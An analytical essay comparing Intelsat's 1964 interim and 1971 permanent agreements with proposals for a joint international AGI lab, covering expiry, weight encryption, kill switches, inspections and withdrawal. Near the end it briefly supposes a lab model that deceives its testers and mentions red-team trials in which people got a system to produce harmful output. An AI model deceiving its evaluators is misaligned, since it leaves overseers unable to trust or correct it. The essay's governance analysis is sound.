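The Europeans restored sanctions on Iran in 2025 partly because they were about to lose the power to do so. The members of Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, also had deadlines, but they could miss them without losing anything. Their 1964 agreement set dates for replacing its temporary terms but kept those terms in force until new ones were ready. The temporary terms favoured the United States, but in 1971 it agreed to new ones that ended its majority.

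### A network with one dominant owner

Intelsat's satellites relayed telephone calls and television between ground stations on different continents. Members shared the cost of the satellites, built their own ground stations, and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they received communications service, access to the technology and a return on their investment.

The United States took part through the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat invested in the network and managed all of it. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed the agreement, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI.

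The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each of the 19 original participants a quota that set its share of the costs and its votes. Comsat, the American participant, had 61 per cent, or $122 million of an expected $200 million. Britain came next with 8.4 per cent, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1 each. Later members could receive no more than 17 per cent in total, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). Forethought gives Comsat's initial share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like a slip because it would have let that share fall just below half.

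Comsat still needed allies for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite. These required 12.5 percentage points of the vote on top of Comsat's own share. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so at first Comsat also needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain decisions about building the first global network, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and Comsat could go ahead with only those three countries' support.

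### Review dates without an expiry date

Under Article IX, the committee that governed Intelsat had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference. The members promised to try to bring the permanent arrangements into force by 1 January 1970.

That last date was only a target. Under Article XV, the agreement "shall remain in effect until the entry into force of the definitive arrangements". The agreement had no other end date, so if the talks failed, Comsat would keep its majority and continue managing the network.

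The promise about the permanent arrangements was also limited. They had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all members a chance to contribute to general policy. But under Article IX, the committee was also to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. The United States had therefore agreed to negotiate, but not to give up its majority or Comsat's job as manager.

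An expiry date might not have helped the other members. If the agreement had lapsed in 1970, they would still have owned shares in the satellites, but Comsat operated them and the United States had the rockets to launch more. Europe had no rocket of its own that could do this until 1979. Like the country with no other research station in the earlier example, most members had more to lose from a lapse than the United States did. The United States would still have suffered politically, because it had promoted Intelsat as a service to the whole world.

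A member could leave on three months' notice. It still had to pay its share of future costs under existing contracts, and the withdrawal article did not provide for a refund of its investment.

### The negotiations

The United States made its opening proposals in October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. According to the American briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, the United States wanted a governing body about the same size as the existing committee and an annual assembly of "generally low key importance". It also wanted Comsat to remain the manager "at least for the present".

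Other members wanted larger changes. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that they wanted a truly international organization instead of one dominated by the United States, and that this was one reason the talks took so long. American officials had expected developing countries to favour one vote for each state, and had kept them out of the original negotiations partly for that reason. By spring 1970 Intelsat had 74 members (COMSAT, 1970), so the founders were a minority.

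The Europeans wanted access to the technology and a say in running the network. They were also interested in a regional satellite system. Such a system was already under discussion in Washington in November 1968, according to *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo from the Office of Telecommunications Management. Another memo, in the National Archives, opposed a proposal on regional systems and suggested asking Latin American and African governments for their views. The memo admitted that American officials had been unable to define a regional system.

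The committee delivered its report in December 1968 and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, both on time. The members could not agree on a text there or at a second conference in early 1970. Japan and Australia then proposed a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. A final conference approved the text in May 1971.

The members also had to decide whether one government could keep the old terms in force by refusing to join. A memo by English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, summarized an American draft on the issue. It concluded that the new arrangements could take effect without every existing member, provided those left out received a fair financial settlement.

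The final text, in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), required acceptance by two-thirds of the existing member states, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. Comsat held more than half of the quotas, so the agreement could not take effect without the United States, but no small group of other members could block it.

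This time, missing the deadline would have had consequences. The new agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and had eighteen months to enter into force. If too few states had accepted it by then, it would have failed and the 1964 terms would have continued. Enough members had accepted it by December 1972, and it took effect in February 1973, less than three weeks before the limit and just over three years after the members' original target.

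### What changed in 1973

| | Interim terms | Permanent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the satellites | The participants, in undivided shares | Intelsat itself |
| Basis for investment shares | Fixed quotas, reduced as others joined | Use of the network, with a minimum share |
| Largest member's vote | 61 per cent at first, and always above half | No more than 40 per cent on the board |
| Assembly of all member states | None | One vote for each state |
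| Manager | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat for up to six years under supervision, then Intelsat's own director general |
| Separate international systems | No specific article | Consultation, then a recommendation from the Assembly |
| Duration | Until replaced | No end date |

The change of ownership was simple because the new organization took over the property, contracts and debts on the day the agreement took effect. The old committee's decisions stayed in force until the new bodies changed them, so the network could keep running.

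The developing countries got their assembly, but it mainly considered general policy and made recommendations. A board of governors ran the network, and its votes still depended on investment. An important decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their voting shares. A governor with 40 per cent of the votes could therefore block a proposal with the help of any three others.

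Comsat's management contract could now run for six years at most, and the director general had to take office by the end of 1976. Comsat stopped managing the network in 1979, as planned, after almost fifteen years as manager.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

The United States benefited from keeping the interim terms, and Forethought reports that American negotiators had wanted them to last as long as possible. The negotiators expected their country's technological lead to shrink and were willing to promise a less favourable agreement later in return for control at the start. Because the target was missed, the United States kept the old terms for three more years.

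The United States wanted other countries' trust, so keeping the 1964 promise mattered to it. That explains why the talks took place, but it explains their result less well. The United States could have called the conference, defended its 1967 proposals and, when nobody else accepted them, let the old terms continue.

A better explanation is that the network needed willing members. An international call needs a ground station at each end, so even with a majority of the votes, the United States could not connect New York to Rio de Janeiro without Brazil's cooperation. The United States also wanted to gain influence in developing countries through Intelsat, which would have been harder if their governments saw Intelsat as an American company with foreign investors. However, members had few other satellite services to join at the time. The Soviet Union proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968,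 but it remained small.

European systems were a more serious threat in the long run. In 1964 the Europeans had concluded that they could not build a rival network, and from 1965 the United States restricted launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. But refusing to launch European satellites would have damaged cooperation elsewhere. According to a document in the State Department's records, an American official wanted to keep Intelsat strong while securing Europe's help with the post-Apollo space programme. He had already given the Europeans preliminary assurances about what Washington would do if Intelsat's Assembly objected to a separate system.

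The final agreement gave the Europeans some of what they wanted. Members planning their own international satellites had to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility and economic harm, but the Assembly could only make a recommendation. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, so accepting the possibility of rivals did the United States little harm at first.

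The United States also had less need of a majority by 1971, because it had already won the decisions it cared about most. It had used its early influence to get satellites placed in geostationary orbit, where they stay above the same point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. The network had reached every continent by 1969. Under the new terms the United States gave up control but kept the largest vote, the headquarters in Washington and, for six more years, its own company as manager.

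The need for members and the prospect of rivals therefore probably mattered more than the promise alone, but the promise meant the United States had to face both issues at a set time.

### Forethought's comparison with an AI project

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They claim only that Intelsat shows how such a project could work, not that the project is desirable. MacAskill later drew heavily on the same model for a detailed proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

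Their argument is mainly about what the United States might accept. Weighted voting gave it control in 1964, but major decisions needed extra votes, which gave its allies some influence. Negotiating with a small group and leaving the permanent terms for later also saved time. The founders signed the interim agreement two years after Congress passed the Comsat law and launched the first satellite eight months later.

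The comparison is weakest on how much the leading country needs its partners. Intelsat earned money by connecting paying users, and each new country made the service more useful to the rest. An AI model can be just as useful to the country that controls it if that country's partners leave. Forethought replies that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands are essential to the chip industry. This would give those allies leverage at the start, but Forethought concedes that the leverage could fade if the United States built up its own industry or had already bought enough chips.

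AI is also developing faster than satellite technology did. Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, while Forethought said that AGI could arrive within five years of when it was writing. An interim phase as long as Intelsat's could therefore cover the whole period in which members made the most important decisions. Early American control of Intelsat determined what kind of satellite everyone would use. Whoever controlled an AI project early on could similarly decide who held the most capable models and what they were allowed to do, and a later change in voting shares might not undo those decisions.

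Military and civilian uses would also be harder to separate for AI than they were for satellites. Armed forces had their own classified satellites, and the 1971 agreement exempted systems used solely for national security. But the same AI model might write commercial software and plan cyberattacks. Forethought accepts that this makes sharing harder, and suggests limiting membership to close allies or giving only the founders full access to the technology. Either restriction would remove much of the pressure for wide membership that helped persuade the United States to compromise over Intelsat.

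An interim agreement's prospects also depend on whether the leading country expects its lead to shrink. The United States expected this in 1964, so it had reason to trade later influence for early control. Forethought recognizes that a country with a growing AI lead would be less willing to make that trade. If such a country did sign an agreement like Intelsat's, it could attend every review, reject every change and keep the interim terms, while needing its partners less and less.

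## A fixed term for a joint AI lab

No governments have yet set up an AI lab on the Intelsat model. The closest is a European research lab that seven countries launched in December 2026, which requires far less of its members than the proposals would. The proposals differ on whether such an agreement should end on a set date or when a condition is met, and the most detailed one does not specify what happens if its members miss their deadline.

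### The European lab

France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. They plan a public consortium that will pool computing time and own a non-profit lab, which will hire researchers and choose projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

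Companies including the American chipmaker AMD have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering whether to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. The organization could outlast this funding, just as the space station agreement outlasts each budget that pays for the station. But without new pledges, the lab would have few resources from about 2032.

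Libnanews reports that the founders have not yet settled the licences for the lab's results, models or weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If the lab publishes everything, the members will have no secrets to divide when it closes. Otherwise, they would do well to agree on who keeps what before the lab produces anything valuable.

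### What the proposals provide for their own end

William MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, published in January 2026 as work in progress, would give a joint lab real power over its members. Nine founders, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The treaty would be "the basis of an interim arrangement", and definitive arrangements would have to follow within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

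Forethought's draft has no clause on withdrawal, on dissolving the organization, or on what happens if the members cannot agree on definitive terms. Intelsat's 1964 agreement dealt with that last problem by staying in force until new terms were ready. Under Forethought's draft, lawyers would have to argue about it, as they did about the NPT. It seems more likely that the interim terms would continue, because the draft sets no expiry date for them. That would suit the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Amendments need two-thirds, so it could block any new terms it disliked and keep its majority.

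Members could also dispute when the five years begin. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. A member that liked the interim terms would have good reason to contest the finding, since those terms would stay in place until the dispute was settled.

Earlier writers often modeled a joint AI lab on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's convention has no end date, though the members can agree to dissolve the organization, and it closes if fewer than five remain. A lab with the same charter would therefore have no fixed term. But closing CERN would neither release secrets nor start a race, because it publishes its results and lets its members build their own accelerators. Closing the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 could do both, because the consortium would be the only body allowed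 to develop advanced AI.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wrote an agreement to restrain AI development rather than a charter for a lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. The halt would therefore end when that condition is met, not on a fixed date. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists separate articles on dispute settlement, amendment and orderly withdrawal.

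In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) names a joint lab as one of the conditions for ending that halt. If the halt ended because a joint lab existed, and the lab's term later ran out, the members would have neither the halt nor the lab. Finke avoids this by assuming that the original limits would continue to bind everyone outside the lab. He also points out that if the halt could end only once a particular state had joined, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out.

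Finke's own proposal uses a fixed term. For five years, NATO's members and China would limit the computing power used to train any one model, while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke does not say what would happen if they could not agree on that choice either, though his recommendation that the agreement "should end after 5 years" suggests it would lapse.

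A party to Finke's agreement could also leave early because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. He chose this period because the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. The notice period is fairly short, since roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied require longer notice.

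Governments are a long way from any of these plans. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss technological cooperation. In Shenzhen that November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Other governments want more. A statement by 21 countries and the European Commission calls for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Scher and colleagues (2026) concede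 that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Two agreements in one

The agreement creating Forethought's lab would be both authorizing and restraining. It would fund and permit joint training, and the lab's members would promise not to train a model of their own with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the lab approved and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

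A lapse of ITER's agreement would only stop joint work, while New START's lapse mainly freed the parties from its limits. If the agreement behind a joint AI lab lapsed, the joint work would stop and national work could begin on the same day. The lapse would also free the chips and researchers that a national project would need most.

The European lab carries much less of this risk, since its founders have announced only shared money and computing time. The 100 million hours a year would keep about 11,400 processors running day and night. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip achieves in training, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost 700 million hours, or about seven years of the whole allocation. Closing the European lab would therefore hardly release enough computing power to start a race.

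### The case that a lapse would be dangerous

A model's weights are a file that is easy to copy. North Korea could keep KEDO's machinery, but it could not duplicate it. A government that had copied the weights could run the model, train it further or give it to someone else. Inspectors could not prove that a government had no copy.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if that is technically feasible, and giving each founder one part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, agreed. The encryption would keep working after a lapse, so any six founders could still rebuild the model without the other three, even if one of those three was the United States. But the chips need decrypted weights to run the model, so a host that controlled the building might have copied them years before the lapse.

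Half of the lab's computing power would be in the United States. To stop the US government from seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI, Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. If the treaty lapsed, the switches would lose their legal basis just when the other members were most likely to want them. Japan, for example, could claim a treaty right to shut down a data centre in Texas until the term ended, but after that the US government could call a shutdown sabotage, and the switch might already have been disconnected.

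The staff would probably stay where they were, because they would work for the contractor. The three companies Forethought names as possible contractors are American or American-owned.

The race could also begin before the end date. Finke warns that developers who are confident an agreement will not be renewed can spend its last months preparing for what comes after. A member that wanted to train alone as soon as the agreement ended would have to start building its data centre at least four months earlier, and more likely a year. A ban on training would not prevent it from building the data centre or ordering chips during that time.

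Something similar happened with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Finke includes in his survey. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons each. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. By then Japanese designers had been working for well over a year on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and construction began in November 1937. The members of an AI lab could also ban preparations, but Finke notes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce.

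Inspections would give each government some idea of what the others were training, but they would end with the term, when the members most needed them. Each government would then have to guess, and would probably overestimate, as NTI fears the United States and Russia will do without New START's data. Satellites would help less than they do with missiles. Governments can count silos in satellite images, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a model or serving customers.

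Supporters of a fixed term can reply that a permanent charter would not prevent most of this. The weights would be just as easy to copy, and the data centres would be on the same territory. A leading member that wanted to go alone could withdraw after only four months under Finke's terms, whereas everyone knows an expiry date years in advance.

This answer is fair for weights and data centres, but it works less well for the race to build AI. A member that withdraws must act first and take the blame, and only that member is freed. If the term lapses, all the members are freed at once, after each has spent a year wondering what the others were building.

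### The case that a lapse would be useful

The founders would have to write the charter before anyone knew what the lab would produce. They would have to guess who should be allowed to use a system able to do almost any job, and what values its developers should train it to follow. A fixed term would let them correct bad guesses, which is the insurance Koremenos describes. Forethought also wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, but puts this last in a list of aims ordered roughly by importance.

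Opponents can answer that renegotiation will come too late for some of those decisions. For example, once the lab has released a model's weights to the public, it cannot recall them, even under a better charter.

Supporters also hope that an expiry date would check the dominant member, but it helps whichever member can best do without the agreement, as the research station example showed. In Forethought's lab, the United States would win most ordinary decisions with its 52 per cent of the votes, and a renewal might be the only time it needed everyone's consent. But after five years it would also have half the cluster and the company that built the model, so it might be glad to see the lab close.

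The other founders' leverage from the chip supply could fade over time, and the lab itself would speed this up. Forethought wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, with half of its computing power in the United States. An early renewal date would therefore help the smaller members more than a late one, because the United States might no longer need them five years after AGI.

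A deadline could also force the members to examine the lab's safety. This is largely the purpose of Finke's first term, because there is no agreed test yet of when development is safe enough. One possible test he discusses is paying people to try to make a model produce harmful output. In one such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and none of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days. Officials with a review deadline to meet might well have stopped after the first result.

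The last argument is that a lapse gives members a way out of a lab that has become unsafe. Suppose the lab's newest model deceives its testers and the United States still wants to train a larger one. Forethought's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not starting a training run, so an ordinary majority could approve the run. The other members could not outvote the United States, but under a fixed term they could refuse to renew.

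Refusing to renew the treaty would end the joint training, but it would let every member continue at home with what it had learned. That would be sensible if the problem were how this particular lab was managed, but it would make matters worse if the models themselves were dangerous. The worried members would then need a way to stop the training without releasing anyone from the ban on rival projects. Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and such a pause is possible only if nobody else is racing ahead.

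### How much could change in one term

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. Researchers measure this length, called the task horizon, by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, the horizon would double 15 times over a five-year term, making it 32,768 times as long. If models could complete one-hour tasks when the members signed the agreement, models at renewal could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 working years.

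This illustrates the pace and is not a forecast. The trend could slow or stop, and it isn't clear what a 16-year task for one person would be. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, as the last column shows.

| Period | Doublings, at four months each | Growth in task horizon | Growth if doubling took seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke's notice period) | 1 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
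| 1 year | 3 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 15 | 32,768 times | 380 times |

Even the slower rate would make a five-year-old charter badly out of date. But governments negotiate slowly, so a very short term would also cause problems. If a renewal takes a year to negotiate, the members would spend half of a two-year term bargaining over the lab's future. The evidence they started from would also be three doublings old by the time they finished.

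So it would be unwise to rely on expiry alone to keep the rules up to date. Forethought's draft lets the organization change the 10²⁷ threshold as the technology develops, without a new treaty. The members could handle most technical limits this way and leave for renewal only the matters that governments must settle, such as votes, membership and who receives the profits.

### One lab under three designs

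Suppose six states, in two rival blocs of three, open a joint lab in January 2028. One state, the leader, hosts 60,000 of the lab's 100,000 chips and thinks it could win a race alone. Its two allies host none, and the other bloc hosts 40,000. The members have encrypted the weights and split the key into six parts, any four of which are enough to decrypt them. Each member has promised not to train large models at home, and the lab's inspectors check that it doesn't. By 2032 the leader wants more votes.

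Under full expiry, the whole agreement ends on 31 December 2032 unless all six members sign a renewal. This gives the leader the most leverage, because it fears a lapse least, and the others may offer it the extra votes. The leader's confidence has this effect even if it is mistaken. But if the leader overrates its chances and asks for too much, the lab closes even though all six members would have been better off keeping it. Each bloc then has three parts of the key and needs a fourth. The leader's allies have no chips, but either of them could sell its part to the other bloc.

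Under tacit renewal, the agreement continues for another two years for every member that hasn't given a year's notice. This gives the advantage to the members who like the present terms. The leader could still leave after giving notice, and would have its chips and one part of the key. The other five would have five parts, more than enough to use the model, but they would still be bound not to train at home while their strongest competitor was free to do so. They could compete through the joint lab, but they would be under pressure to drop its safety rules to keep up.

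The third design has a permanent charter, but the lab's authority to start large training runs expires each year unless four members, including at least one from each bloc, vote to renew it. If the vote fails, joint training stops but the ban on national training stays. The table compares the designs on the day after renewal fails.

| | Full expiry | Tacit renewal, no notice given | Tacit renewal, after the leader leaves | Permanent charter, training authority expired |
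|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Each member has its part; no rules on combining them | Unchanged | The other five can still use the model | Stay in joint custody; existing models can run |
| Compute | Each host keeps the chips on its soil | Unchanged | The leader keeps 60,000 chips, the lab 40,000 | Available for existing models and safety research |
| Staff | Free to join national projects | Unchanged | The leader's nationals probably go home | Still employed by the lab |
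| Inspections | End everywhere | Continue | End in the leader's territory | Continue |
| National training | Legal for all six | Banned | Legal for the leader only | Banned |

The permanent charter does the least damage in a deadlock, because joint work stops while the limits on national work stay in force. It gives leverage to the members that can best tolerate a pause. Some would use it to insist on safety tests, and others might trade their votes for unrelated concessions, as Russia did with its veto over aid to Syria.

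This design also works badly if an important competitor is outside the lab. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a joint lab had the same lead over a non-member, a seven-month pause would erase it, provided the outsider kept its usual pace. The leader would grow more impatient each month and might withdraw. A permanent charter would therefore still need careful withdrawal rules, ideally with a notice period longer than the time it takes to build a data centre.

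### Duties that would have to survive

Whichever design they chose, the members would want some duties to outlast the agreement, or at least to bind a member that had left. The safeguards on American nuclear fuel survive in this way, and inspectors can check compliance by measuring the plutonium and comparing it with the records. Duties covering the lab's files would be harder to check, because copying a file doesn't change the original.

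A duty to guard the weights would therefore need technical measures to support it. In the example, any three members could make the encrypted weights unusable by destroying their parts of the key, because only three parts would remain and decryption requires four. Either bloc could do this without the other's consent. This would help prevent a rush to obtain the key after a lapse, but it would not help if someone already had a full copy.

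Secrecy would depend on researchers keeping the lab's methods to themselves. One who took them to a national project could be taken to court, but probably in their own country, whose government might want the methods. The members could at least keep the duty of secrecy short. If progress continued at one doubling every four months, a two-year-old method would be six doublings out of date, so a promise to stay silent for a few years would protect most of what mattered.

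Incident reporting should be the easiest duty to preserve because it does not have to belong to the lab. The United States and China plan a separate channel for it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. If they manage both, the channel could continue after a joint lab ends, as the 1988 agreement on missile launches did after New START expired.

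Inspection would be the hardest part to preserve. The inspectors would need their own treaty and budget, as the IAEA has, or their organization would close with the lab. A host country could still refuse to let them in, as Russia and Iran have done.

If the inspectors caught a former member breaking its promises, governments would still have to apply the penalties, and even a snapback in the Security Council could not force them to. Finke assumes that a great power would mainly risk its reputation, and he doubts that reputation would matter much if countries with advanced AI no longer gained from trading with the rest. Some researchers he cites suggest that members could hold keys to one another's AI chips and shut down a cheat's data centres by withholding the keys. Finke hopes for such a system but does not count on it.

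That leaves the countries that make the chips, which could stop selling to a state that broke its promises and would not need a United Nations vote to do so. But an embargo would not affect the 60,000 chips that the leader in the example already had. For the threat to be effective, the members would have to limit how many chips each member could host or stockpile while the agreement was still in force.
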